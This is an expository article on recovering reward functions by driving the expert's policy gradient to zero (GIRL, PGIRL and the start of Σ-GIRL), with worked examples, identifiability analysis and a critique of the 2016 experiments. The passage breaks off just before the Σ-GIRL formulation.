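# Recovering a reward by making the expert's policy gradient vanish: first-order and second-order optimality

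## Rewards, policies and the gradient of expected return

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour the reward function it is maximising. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number the agent collects at each step, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem has roots in control theory. Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control policies could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) published the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

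If an expert's policy maximises expected reward, a small change to the policy leaves that expectation unchanged to first order, so the gradient of expected reward is zero at that policy. One family of methods therefore looks for rewards under which the expert's gradient is zero, without working out the best behaviour under each candidate reward. The gradient can also be zero at minima and saddle points, so later methods examine curvature as well.

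### Copying the behaviour or recovering the reward

The simpler way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behavioural cloning treats the expert's recorded states and actions as a supervised learning problem. It takes a family of policies with adjustable parameters and picks the parameters that make the recorded actions most likely, without using a reward. Neu and Szepesvári (2007) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that samples are sparse in situations the expert tends to avoid, so the copy may behave badly after a mistake takes it off the expert's usual path.

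A reward can also remain useful when the environment's dynamics change. The old policy may then be wrong, but if the task is the same, anyone who knows the reward can compute a new policy. *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, 2017) adds that a robot whose body differs from its human demonstrator's may be unable to follow any policy close to the human's, and its closest imitation can be worse than the policy it would find by optimising the reward. Sometimes the reward itself is the goal, as in preference elicitation, an example Ramachandran and Amir give. Economists have a related reason for recovering rewards, which Cao and colleagues trace to Lucas's critique of econometric models. Observed decision rules shift when the regulations around them shift, so a forecaster needs to know the incentives behind the rules.

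Matching the expert in the same environment does not require recovering the expert's reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, although the algorithm may never recover that reward. The main reasons to recover it are therefore to transfer it to other environments and to explain the expert's behavior.

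### The definitions

A Markov decision process consists of states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A stochastic policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ with parameter vector $\theta \in \mathbb{R}^d$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The expert's parameters are $\theta_E$.

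Most of the methods below write the reward as a weighted sum of $q$ known features, $R_\omega(s,a)=\omega_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+\omega_q\phi_q(s,a)$. Abbeel and Ng used this form for tasks such as driving, where a person can name the desiderata but finds it hard to say how to trade them off. The weights $\omega$ are then the unknowns. The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards it can expect:

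$$J(\theta,\omega)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R_\omega(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35.

The state occupancy $\rho_\theta(s)=\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ under the policy. The Q-function $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The value $V_\theta(s)$ is the average of $Q_\theta(s,a)$ over the policy's action probabilities, and the advantage $A_\theta(s,a)=Q_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s)$ measures how much better an action is than that average.

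### The policy gradient and how to estimate it

The policy gradient theorem expresses the derivative of the return in these terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\omega)=\sum_s\rho_\theta(s)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q_\theta(s,a).$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, called the score, is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of action $a$ fastest. The policy gradient sums the scores over states and actions, weighting each by its Q-value and by the occupancy of the state-action pair. Since the action probabilities in a state always sum to one, the scores there average to zero under the policy, so subtracting any function of the state from $Q_\theta$ leaves the gradient unchanged. Subtracting $V_\theta$ replaces $Q_\theta$ with the advantage. Two properties of the gradient matter later. States the policy never visits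 contribute nothing to it, because their occupancy is zero, and it is linear in $\omega$, because the Q-function is linear in the reward.

The formula needs a Q-function, which nobody has when the reward is unknown and the dynamics perhaps are too. An equivalent form avoids it. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory $(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)$, $p_\theta(\tau)$ its probability and $G(\tau)$ its discounted reward. Because $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$,

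$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy terms depend on $\theta$. Hence the gradient is $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$, which does not contain the unknown dynamics.

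REINFORCE, the oldest estimator of this kind, replaces the expectation with an average over $N$ sampled trajectories:

$$\hat\nabla_\theta J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big(\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^i_t\mid s^i_t)\Big)\big(G(\tau_i)-b\big).$$

The constant $b$ is a baseline. It does not change the expected value of the gradient estimate, again because scores average to zero, but it can greatly reduce the variance. Take a one-step problem with two actions, where the first has return 1 and the second has return 0, and a policy that picks the first with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$ each action has probability 0.5, the scores are $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, and the true gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, a single-sample estimate is either 0.5 or 0. With $b=0.5$, it is either $0.5\times0.5$ or $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)$, both of which equal 0.25, so the variance is zero. For a single parameter,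 the variance-minimising baseline is the average of the squared score times the return, divided by the average squared score, which here is 0.5.

Perfect cancellation is a luxury of the toy problem. On long trajectories REINFORCE is noisy, partly because it multiplies every reward by the scores of all actions, including those taken after the reward arrived. An action cannot affect an earlier reward, so these products are zero on average and add only noise. The estimator G(PO)MDP leaves them out. It multiplies the reward at time $t$ by the scores of the actions up to time $t$ only, and it allows a separate baseline $b_t$ for each time step:

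$$\hat\nabla_\theta J=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_t\Big(\sum_{t'\le t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a^i_{t'}\mid s^i_{t'})\Big)\big(\gamma^tR_\omega(s^i_t,a^i_t)-b_t\big).$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, these estimators need fresh trajectories each time the policy changes. The inverse problem needs only the gradient at the expert's policy, and the demonstrations are already samples from that policy. A new candidate reward changes $R_\omega(s_t,a_t)$ but not the scores, so one batch of demonstrations serves for every candidate. However, computing the scores requires the expert's policy $\pi_{\theta_E}$ in differentiable form, which the demonstrations do not supply. Analysts usually estimate it by behavioural cloning, the method that inverse reinforcement learning was meant to improve on.

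### Curvature: a hill, a bowl and a saddle

At a maximum in the interior of the parameter space, the gradient is zero. This is the first-order condition, and any point that meets it is a stationary point. Distinguishing between kinds of stationary point requires the Hessian, the $d\times d$ matrix $H$ of second derivatives of the return with respect to the policy parameters. A small step $\Delta$ from a stationary point changes the return by approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$. $H$ has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the return along them.

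Three functions of two variables show the cases, all with zero gradient at the origin.

| Function | Eigenvalues of the Hessian | Shape at the origin |
|---|---|---|
| $-x^2-y^2$ | $-2,\,-2$ | hill: every step goes down |
| $x^2+y^2$ | $2,\,2$ | bowl: every step goes up |
| $xy$ | $1,\,-1$ | saddle: up along $x=y$, down along $x=-y$ |

The saddle shows why one has to compute eigenvalues. Both diagonal entries of its Hessian are zero, so the function looks flat when only $x$ or only $y$ changes. The second-order condition for a maximum is that no eigenvalue is positive. If the gradient is zero and all eigenvalues are negative, the point is a strict local maximum. If no eigenvalue is positive but at least one is zero, the point may or may not be a maximum. For example, $-x^2-y^4$ and $-x^2+y^4$ have the same Hessian at the origin, but only the first has a maximum there. The policy Hessian,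 like the gradient, can be estimated from trajectories without a model of the dynamics, but the estimate is noisier.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even a perfect record of an optimal policy does not determine the reward. The zero reward is always a solution, because under it every policy is optimal. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged and multiplies the gradient by the same constant. A search for a reward with a small gradient therefore has to fix the reward's scale, or it will shrink the reward to zero.

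A less obvious freedom is potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\chi$ of the state and add $\gamma\chi(s')-\chi(s)$ to the reward for each transition from $s$ to $s'$. Along a trajectory the discounted additions cancel in pairs, and for a bounded $\chi$ all that remains is $-\chi(s_0)$. The return becomes

$$J'(\theta)=J(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\mu}[\chi(s_0)],$$

which differs from the old return by a number that no choice of $\theta$ affects. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that any change beyond shaping and positive linear transformation may fail to do so unless one assumes more about the decision process. For gradient methods the consequence is stronger than preserved optimality. The gradient and the Hessian are the same before and after shaping at every $\theta$, so neither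 can distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. A reward that consists of nothing but a shaping term has zero gradient and zero Hessian everywhere. In a task that never ends, constant rewards belong to this class.

How much of the reward stays undetermined depends on the expert. Cao and colleagues calculate this for an expert who receives a bonus for randomness and therefore takes every action with some probability. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries and the policy fixes $n(k-1)$ of them, which leaves one free number per state. A world of 100 states and 4 actions has 400 reward entries, of which 100 stay undetermined however long one watches the expert. An expert without the bonus reveals less about the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that one may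 freely choose a value for every state, set the rewards of the optimal actions to agree with those values, and give every other action any reward low enough to keep it inferior.

The ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays fixed, since all these rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour, but it damages the argument from transfer. Suppose that from the starting state the action *left* leads to a room $L$ and gives a reward of 0, while *right* leads to another room and gives 1, and that the episode ends one step after either room. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and shape the reward with $\chi(L)=10$ and $\chi=0$ elsewhere. *Left* now gives 9 and leaving $L$ gives $-10$, so the discounted total is still $9-0.9\times10=0$. Now suppose *left* goes straight to the exit instead. An agent that stored the shaped reward as a table over states and actions gets 9 for *left* against 1 for *right*, and chooses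 wrongly. Storing rewards by next state as well does not help, because the step from the start to the exit never occurred during the demonstrations and its reward could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards depend on the next state, the learnt reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the dynamics differ between training and deployment. For the randomising expert, however, Cao and colleagues show that observing its behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an additive constant.

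With a single environment, an algorithm needs a further criterion to choose among the rewards that fit the observed policy. Ng and Russell preferred the reward that most sharply distinguishes the observed policy from other policies, while others used maximum entropy.

### The cost of solving the forward problem

Most early methods tested a candidate reward by solving the forward problem, which means finding an optimal policy for that reward. They then compared the policy with the demonstrations, adjusted the reward and repeated the process. (Ng and Russell's linear program for a fully known policy is an exception, but it requires the transition probabilities.) In each round, for example, Neu and Szepesvári's method computes the optimal Q-function for the current reward, then solves another equation of the same size for each reward parameter to find how the Q-function changes with that parameter.

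Each of these solutions takes a lot of computation. Evaluating one policy exactly by matrix inversion takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ states, or a billion for 1,000 states. Value iteration, the standard alternative, is only guaranteed to shrink the error by a factor of $\gamma$ with each sweep over the states, so at $\gamma=0.99$ a hundredfold reduction can take about 460 sweeps. These figures assume known dynamics and finitely many states. Otherwise, the inner problem is a full reinforcement learning run that needs new interaction with the environment for every candidate reward, and someone who has only a log of human driving may have no environment to use. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists this repeated inner problem among the main challenges of the field.

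The policy gradient can rule out a candidate reward without an inner loop to compute that reward's optimal policy. A reward is rejected if the gradient of its expected return is nonzero at $\theta_E$, and this gradient can be estimated from the demonstrations alone. Gradient Inverse Reinforcement Learning (GIRL) turns this test into a search over the weights $\omega$.

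## Choosing the reward under which the expert's gradient is smallest

Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, introduced GIRL. The algorithm holds the expert's policy fixed and looks for the reward parameters that make the policy gradient there as small as possible:

$$\omega_A=\arg\min_\omega\ \frac1y\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta_E,\omega)\big\|_x^y,\qquad x,y\ge 1.$$

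Here $x$ selects the norm and $y$ is the power it is raised to. Pirotta and Restelli set both to 2, so the objective is half the squared Euclidean length of the gradient. If the expert's policy is optimal for some reward in the family, the objective is zero at that reward.

GIRL estimates this gradient from the demonstrations with REINFORCE or G(PO)MDP, then uses an optimiser to adjust $\omega$ to minimise the gradient's squared length. These estimators need differentiable action probabilities, which a deterministic expert doesn't provide. Pirotta and Restelli therefore make the policy random by adding Gaussian noise to continuous actions or by using a softmax policy over discrete ones.

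They also state that the objective is convex in $\omega$ whenever the reward is convex in $\omega$. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so a standard descent method would then find the best reward in the family. The claim is true for rewards linear in $\omega$. The gradient is then linear in $\omega$ too, so at a weighted average of two weight vectors it is the same weighted average of their gradients, and the length of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the lengths. For convex rewards in general, however, the claim is false. Take a one-step problem with two actions that pay $\omega^2$ and 1. Both payments are convex in $\omega$, but the gradient is proportional to $\omega^2-1$, and the square of that is zero at $\omega=-1$ and $\omega=1$ but positive between them. The claim fails because the gradient multiplies rewards by scores, which are negative for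 some actions, and a convex function multiplied by a negative number becomes concave. GIRL still applies to nonlinear rewards, but without the guarantee. Even when the objective is convex, this only helps the search over $\omega$ and is no evidence that $\theta_E$ maximises the return.

Pirotta and Restelli restrict the weights of a linear reward to the unit simplex, so the weights are non-negative and sum to one. This excludes the zero reward and fixes the scale. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves the gradient's length unchanged, so the length cannot determine the reward's sign, but requiring non-negative weights does.

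Pirotta and Restelli describe this restriction as "without loss of generality", but that is true only if the analyst already knows whether the expert likes or dislikes each feature. Including both $\phi$ and $-\phi$ does not solve this, because equal weights on the two cancel, so the simplex again allows the zero reward. A constant feature causes a similar problem in a task that never ends, because GIRL can put all the weight on it.

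### An example with two targets

Consider a problem with one state and one decision. The expert draws an action $a$ from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and two features penalise the squared distance of the action from 1 and from $-1$:

$$\phi_1=-(a-1)^2,\qquad \phi_2=-(a+1)^2.$$

Their expected values are $-(\theta-1)^2-\sigma^2$ and $-(\theta+1)^2-\sigma^2$, with derivatives $-2(\theta-1)$ and $-2(\theta+1)$. An expert at $\theta_E=0.5$ therefore has feature gradients of $1$ and $-3$. Raising the mean slightly would improve the $\phi_1$ return at rate 1 and worsen the $\phi_2$ return at rate 3. The two effects cancel when

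$$\omega_1-3\omega_2=0,\qquad \omega_1+\omega_2=1,$$

which gives $\omega=(0.75,\,0.25)$. To check the answer, put these weights back into the return:

$$J(\theta)=-0.75(\theta-1)^2-0.25(\theta+1)^2-\sigma^2=-(\theta-0.5)^2-0.75-\sigma^2.$$

The maximum is at $\theta=0.5$, the expert's mean. Without the simplex constraint, every point on the line $\omega_1=3\omega_2$ would also make the gradient zero, including $(-0.75,-0.25)$, under which 0.5 is the worst mean the expert could have chosen.

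### When no reward in the family fits

GIRL returns weights even if the smallest gradient it can find is well above zero. Pirotta and Restelli name three possible causes: the family does not contain the expert's reward, the expert is not optimal, or there are too few demonstrations for a reliable estimate. They interpret the result as the reward that induces the least change in the policy parameters. A step of gradient ascent moves the parameters by the step size times the length of the gradient, so for a given step size, the reward with the smallest gradient moves them least.

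The optimum can be far from the expert's policy even when the first gradient step is short, because the expected return can keep rising slowly over a long distance. Pirotta and Restelli warn that unless the gradient is small, the optimal policy for the recovered weights can be arbitrarily different from the expert's, and that what counts as small depends on the problem.

When the minimum gradient norm is above zero, the reward GIRL returns depends on the units of the features. If the expert in the example moves to $\theta=1.5$, the feature gradients become $-1$ and $-5$. No weights on the simplex cancel them, and GIRL returns $\omega=(1,0)$. This is a sensible answer, because the best mean under $\phi_1$ alone is 1, the closest to 1.5 that any weights on the simplex can give. But if $\phi_1$ is recorded in units that multiply it by 10, its gradient becomes $-10$. The gradient under $\phi_2$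 is now smaller in magnitude, so GIRL returns $\omega=(0,1)$, a reward whose best mean is $-1$. For an expert at 0.5, the same change of units would be harmless, because the weights would adjust to give the same reward up to scale.

Neu and Szepesvári had criticized Abbeel and Ng's algorithm for a similar sensitivity to feature scales. Their own method also uses a gradient, but it differentiates the squared difference between the expert's observed action probabilities and those of a near-optimal policy for the candidate reward. It follows this gradient with respect to the reward parameters and solves the forward problem again at every step. They allowed 100 iterations in a 10-by-10 grid world and 1,000 in a sailing task, and they called the repeated solving a significant barrier to using the method.

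Neu and Szepesvári's method uses its extra computation to find the behaviour that a reward produces, which GIRL never does, and compare it with the expert's. With the expert at 1.5, a comparison of optimal means would choose $\phi_1$ in either set of units.

### Solving for the weights directly

For a linear reward, the search is unnecessary. Let $M$ be the gradient matrix, with $d$ rows and $q$ columns, whose column $i$ is the policy gradient of feature $i$ alone. The full gradient is $M\omega$, so the task is to find non-negative weights $\omega$ in the null space of $M$, the set of vectors that $M$ sends to zero. Pirotta and Restelli's version for this case, PGIRL (Plane GIRL), uses the Gram matrix $G=M^{\top}M$, which contains the inner products between the feature gradients. Because $\omega^{\top}G\omega=\|M\omega\|^2$, $G$ and $M$ have the same null space.

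Forming $G$ takes on the order of $q^2d$ operations and finding its null space on the order of $q^3$, so the total cost is $O(q^2d+q^3)$ once the feature gradients are known. With 5 features and 1,000 policy parameters this comes to roughly 25,000 operations. In the example with the expert at 0.5, $M=(1\ \ {-3})$ and

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&-3\\-3&9\end{pmatrix},$$

whose null space consists of the multiples of $(3,1)$. Rescaled to sum to one, this is again $(0.75,\,0.25)$.

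When the gradients are estimated with noise, there may be no nonzero weights that make the expert's gradient vanish. Suppose a policy has two parameters and the true feature gradients are $(1,2)$ and $(-3,-6)$, which the weights $(0.75,\,0.25)$ cancel exactly. If the last entry is estimated as $-5.5$ instead of $-6$, the two gradients no longer lie on one line and only zero weights cancel them. Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, give this as the reason GIRL minimises a norm. In this example, the weights summing to 1 that minimise the norm are about $(0.74,\,0.26)$, and they leave a gradient of length 0.06.

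Linear algebra can also find that minimum. Solving $Gu=\mathbf 1$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, and rescaling $u$ to sum to one gives the weights that minimise $\|M\omega\|$ among all weights that sum to one. This works because at such a minimum the derivative of $\|M\omega\|^2$, which is $2G\omega$, has the same value in every coordinate. The vector $u$ is perpendicular to the plane through the $q$ columns of $G$, which is probably what Pirotta and Restelli mean when they write that a full-rank $G$ identifies a unique plane. However, their formula puts the weights in the null space of $G$, which contains only the zero vector if $G$ has full rank. Unlike GIRL's constrained search, the linear solution does not require non-negative weights, so a poor estimate can produce negative ones.

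Even when the gradients are exact, having too many features can leave the weights undetermined. The condition $M\omega=0$ gives $d$ equations, and requiring the weights to sum to one adds another. With $q=d+1$ features, these equations can still determine a single answer, as they did for one policy parameter and two features. With more features, any solution whose weights are all positive has infinitely many other solutions around it.

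Several rewards can make the gradient vanish if the example has a third feature, $\phi_3=-a^4$, and $\sigma^2=0.25$. The expected value of $a^4$ is $\theta^4+6\theta^2\sigma^2+3\sigma^4$, so the gradient of $\phi_3$ at $\theta=0.5$ is $-2$. The gradient then vanishes under the weights $(0.75,\,0.25,\,0)$, $(\tfrac23,\,0,\,\tfrac13)$ and every mixture of the two, and 0.5 is the best mean under all of them. The demonstrations therefore give no evidence for one of these rewards over another, even though without noise in the actions the best action would still be 0.5 under $(0.75,\,0.25,\,0)$ but about 0.68 under $(\tfrac23,\,0,\,\tfrac13)$.

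Pirotta and Restelli point out that the user generally controls both $q$ and $d$ and can avoid the situation by design. Otherwise the method needs a further criterion, and their experiments used an $\ell^{1/2}$-norm penalty, which favours rewards with few active features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), which starts from the Bellman optimality condition and a transition matrix for each action, also has to choose among many admissible rewards. It maximises the margin by which the expert's policy beats the alternatives and penalises rewards that are not sparse. Sparsity is a reasonable preference, but the analyst imposes it rather than inferring it from the expert's behaviour.

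Pirotta and Restelli also recommend first deleting redundant features, such as constants, duplicates and features that are never active under the expert's policy. This is good advice for the features themselves, but for PGIRL they apply it to the gradient matrix and keep only linearly independent columns. Taken literally, this goes too far, because nonzero weights can cancel the columns only if the columns are linearly dependent. In the two-target example, the rule would delete one of the two features and so rule out the correct answer.

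### The weights as exchange rates

Pirotta and Restelli arrived at PGIRL from multi-objective optimisation, which treats the $q$ feature returns $J_1,\dots,J_q$ as separate goals. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves one of these returns without lowering another, and the return vectors of all such policies form the Pareto front. If a policy maximises a weighted sum of the returns with all weights positive, its return vector lies on this front.

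A small change $\Delta$ in the policy parameters changes the vector of feature returns by approximately $M^{\top}\Delta$, where $M$ is the gradient matrix, and these changes span the plane tangent to the front at the expert. If $M\omega=0$, then $\omega^{\top}M^{\top}\Delta=0$ for every $\Delta$, so the weight vector is normal to the tangent plane. Each column of $G$ is the change in feature returns from moving the policy along the gradient of a single feature.

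In the two-target example, the front consists of the policies with $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$. At $\theta = 0.5$ the tangent direction is $(1,-3)$, so the expert could gain one unit of $J_1$ by giving up three units of $J_2$. An expert who declines both this trade and its reverse must value a unit of $J_1$ three times as highly as a unit of $J_2$, so the weights are $0.75$ and $0.25$.

The failure at $\theta=1.5$ occurs because lowering the mean there improves both returns, so the policy is not on the front and no exchange rate makes it optimal. A policy is called Pareto-stationary if some weighted sum of the feature gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that sum to one. In the smooth, unconstrained setting considered here, every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto-stationary, but the converse is false because gradients also cancel at minima and saddle points.

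### How gradient errors become weight errors

How far off are the weights if the feature gradients are slightly wrong? Pirotta and Restelli give a bound for an expert whose reward really is a weighted sum of the chosen features:

$$\|\omega_E-\omega_A\|_2\le\sqrt{2\Big(1-\sqrt{1-(\varepsilon/\rho)^2}\Big)}.$$

Here $\omega_E$ are the expert's true weights, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any feature gradient, measured as a Euclidean distance. The quantity $\rho$ is the radius of the largest $(q-1)$-dimensional ball that fits inside the convex hull of the $q$ estimated feature gradients, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all as points.

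The right-hand side is the distance between two unit vectors at an angle whose sine is $\varepsilon/\rho$. The bound is about 0.10 when $\varepsilon/\rho$ is 0.1, and about 0.52 when it is 0.5. When $\varepsilon$ reaches $\rho$, the bound equals $\sqrt2$, the greatest distance between two points of the simplex, so it rules out no point of the simplex.

In the two-target example, the hull is the interval from $-3$ to $1$, and $\rho=2$. Suppose both gradient estimates are too high by 0.2, so the measured gradients are $1.2$ and $-2.8$. The ratio is then 0.1, and the recovered weights are $(0.7,\,0.3)$, which are about 0.07 from the true weights and within the bound of 0.10. If both estimates are too high by 1, the measured gradients are $2$ and $-2$, and the recovered weights are $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which are 0.35 from the true weights and within the bound of 0.52.

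A small $\varepsilon$ is therefore not enough. If all the feature gradients lie close to a single line in a problem with three or more features, $\rho$ is tiny and a slight error can tilt the plane far. If there are more than $d+1$ features, the hull is too flat to hold a ball of the required dimension, so $\rho$ is zero and the bound does not apply. An analyst can compute $\rho$ from the estimates, but $\varepsilon$ has to come from a separate statistical argument and should include the error from cloning the expert's policy, which the theorem does not treat separately.

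### The 2016 experiments

Most of Pirotta and Restelli's tests use linear-quadratic regulators, problems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the reward is a negative quadratic function of both. They tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. For each, they drew 20 random weight vectors for the expert and generated 5 datasets per weight vector, with between 10 and 1,000 episodes of demonstrations. In these tests the algorithms knew the expert's policy parameters exactly, so the only source of error was the gradient estimate.

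In two dimensions, GIRL did not recover the weights when it used REINFORCE or G(PO)MDP without a baseline. Its error with 1,000 episodes was larger than the error of the baseline versions with 10. Pirotta and Restelli dropped the estimators without a baseline from the accuracy comparisons in higher dimensions.

The two-target example suggests why the gap was so wide. With $\sigma=1$ and a constant cost of 100 added to $\phi_1$, the true gradient is still 1, but a single-sample estimate has a standard deviation of about 103 without a baseline and 2.8 with the best one. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about a million demonstrated actions without the baseline and 800 with it. Rewards in the regulator are all costs, and the multi-dimensional runs started far from the target state, so the returns probably contained a large offset of this kind.

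With baselines, the error in the weights fell with more episodes in 5, 10 and 20 dimensions. The choice of estimator made no significant difference. The comparison included REINFORCE, G(PO)MDP and eNAC, which estimates the natural gradient, a version of the policy gradient that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. In a separate two-dimensional test, Pirotta and Restelli plotted the plane that PGIRL found with the known Pareto front. With 1,000 episodes, the plane was almost tangent to the front.

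PGIRL was much faster than GIRL. The table gives average run times in five dimensions. GIRL was fastest with eNAC and slowest with plain G(PO)MDP at every sample size.

| Episodes | PGIRL, all estimators | GIRL with eNAC | GIRL with plain G(PO)MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02–0.04 s | 3.2 s | 46 s |
| 100 | about 0.17 s | 32 s | 250 s |
| 1,000 | about 1.7 s | 257 s | 3,613 s |

PGIRL estimates only one gradient per feature, while Pirotta and Restelli let GIRL's optimiser evaluate its objective up to 500 times. Much of this difference looks avoidable, because for a linear reward GIRL could also compute the gradient matrix once and reuse it, so each evaluation would require only a single small matrix multiplication. The slower procedure is needed for nonlinear rewards, which PGIRL cannot handle.

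In a further test, the algorithms were not given the expert's policy and had to estimate it from the demonstrations by maximum likelihood. The test used a one-dimensional regulator with reward $-\omega_1s^2-\omega_2a^2$, in which the expert's average action is a linear function of the state. Pirotta and Restelli fitted three kinds of policy: the correct linear form, a cubic polynomial, and a sum of five Gaussian bumps spread over the state space. With the linear and cubic policies, the error fell smoothly with more data. With the Gaussian bumps, it still fell for REINFORCE and G(PO)MDP with baselines, but eNAC did not improve even with 1,000 episodes. The reward could therefore be recovered despite some error in the assumed form of the policy, though this problem had only two reward weights.

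The last experiment used mountain car, a standard benchmark in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. It compared PGIRL with four other methods. One was an ordinary classifier that copies the expert's actions, and another was REPS, a relative-entropy method that reweights trajectories from a non-expert policy. The other two, SCIRL and CSI, turn reward recovery into supervised learning (Metelli, 2017). SCIRL trains a classifier that scores each action by the weighted features expected to follow it, and uses the learnt weights as the reward. CSI trains a classifier, treats its scores as Q-values and computes a reward from them using the Bellman equation. For PGIRL, Pirotta and Restelli solved the forward problem once, after recovering the reward, and counted the steps the resulting policy took to reach the goal.

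PGIRL did best when demonstrations were very scarce and ranked in the middle as they became more plentiful. Its policies took slightly more steps than those of SCIRL and CSI, which Pirotta and Restelli attribute to its reward favouring lower speeds on the approach to the goal. They also note that SCIRL and CSI generate extra samples heuristically. The comparison may have favoured PGIRL because the expert took a random action 10% of the time. Pirotta and Restelli argue that this did not affect the other methods, but elsewhere in the paper they list a deterministic expert among the requirements of SCIRL and CSI.

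A method can achieve a low step count without finding the expert's reward, and in this experiment the gradient gave PGIRL little information about that reward. The reward had 49 features, on a seven-by-seven grid over position and velocity. The policy used a first-degree polynomial in the state for each action, giving nine parameters with the benchmark's usual three actions. Nine equations leave at least 40 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the gradient, so the constraints on the weights and the preference for sparse rewards largely determined which weights PGIRL chose.

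## When the measured gradient is not zero: noise, imperfect experts and learners

On real demonstrations, the smallest gradient that GIRL can find is almost never exactly zero. Pirotta and Restelli name three causes, which are too few trajectories, missing reward features and a suboptimal expert. Error in the policy fitted to the expert is a fourth. These causes need different remedies, and more data does not remove all of them.

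A shortage of trajectories is the easiest problem to handle. The gradient estimate is an average over trajectories, so its error is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, and the spread between trajectories gives a rough estimate of that error.

An error in the fitted policy is harder to notice because the gradient can still be zero. Suppose behavioural cloning gives a mean of 0.6 in the two-target example instead of 0.5. At 0.6 the feature gradients are 0.8 and $-3.2$. The weights $(0.8,\,0.2)$ cancel them, so the recovered reward is the one that makes 0.6 optimal. If the policy has too many parameters for the weights to cancel every component of the gradient, an error of this kind usually leaves a nonzero gradient. More demonstrations correct the error only if the policy class contains the expert's policy.

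Missing features and a suboptimal expert can produce identical data, so the demonstrations alone can't show which is present. An expert whose mean is 1.5 might be aiming at 2, a target that neither feature represents, or aiming at 1 and missing. Someone sure that the features are complete can conclude that the expert is suboptimal, while someone sure that the expert is optimal can conclude that a feature is missing.

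### How noise biases the plain norm

Sampling noise makes the recovered weights less precise, and it also shifts them in a particular direction. Let $\hat M=M+U$ be the measured gradient matrix, where $U$ is an error with mean zero. For any fixed weights,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat M\omega\|^2=\|M\omega\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|U\omega\|^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the measured gradient, and it depends on $\omega$. Minimising the measured length therefore favours weights that keep the noise small, even if they do not cancel the true gradient.

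Take a policy with many parameters, each with true feature gradients of $1$ and $-3$, and suppose that the estimates for the second feature carry independent noise of variance 4. If $w$ is the weight on the second feature, the expected squared gradient per parameter is

$$(1-4w)^2+4w^2.$$

The true weight is 0.25, but the expected value is smallest at $w=0.20$. Averaging over more policy parameters does not help, because it only brings the measured value closer to this expectation. Ten times as many trajectories would cut the variance to 0.4 and move the minimum to 0.244. The second feature loses weight because its gradient is measured poorly, regardless of how much the expert cares about it.

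### Measuring the gradient in standard errors

Ramponi and colleagues correct this bias with Σ-GIRL, which accounts for the uncertainty of each entry of the gradient matrix. They treat $\hat M$ as a draw from a Gaussian centred on the true matrix, with covariance $\Sigma/N$ for $N$ trajectories. The central limit theorem justifies this, since $\hat M$ is an average over independent trajectories. $\Sigma$ has $dq$ rows and columns, one for each entry of the matrix.

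If the expert is optimal, the true matrix sends the true weights to zero. Σ-GIRL therefore looks for the weights $\omega$ and the corrected matrix $M$ that make the measurement most likely while satisfying $M\omega=0$:

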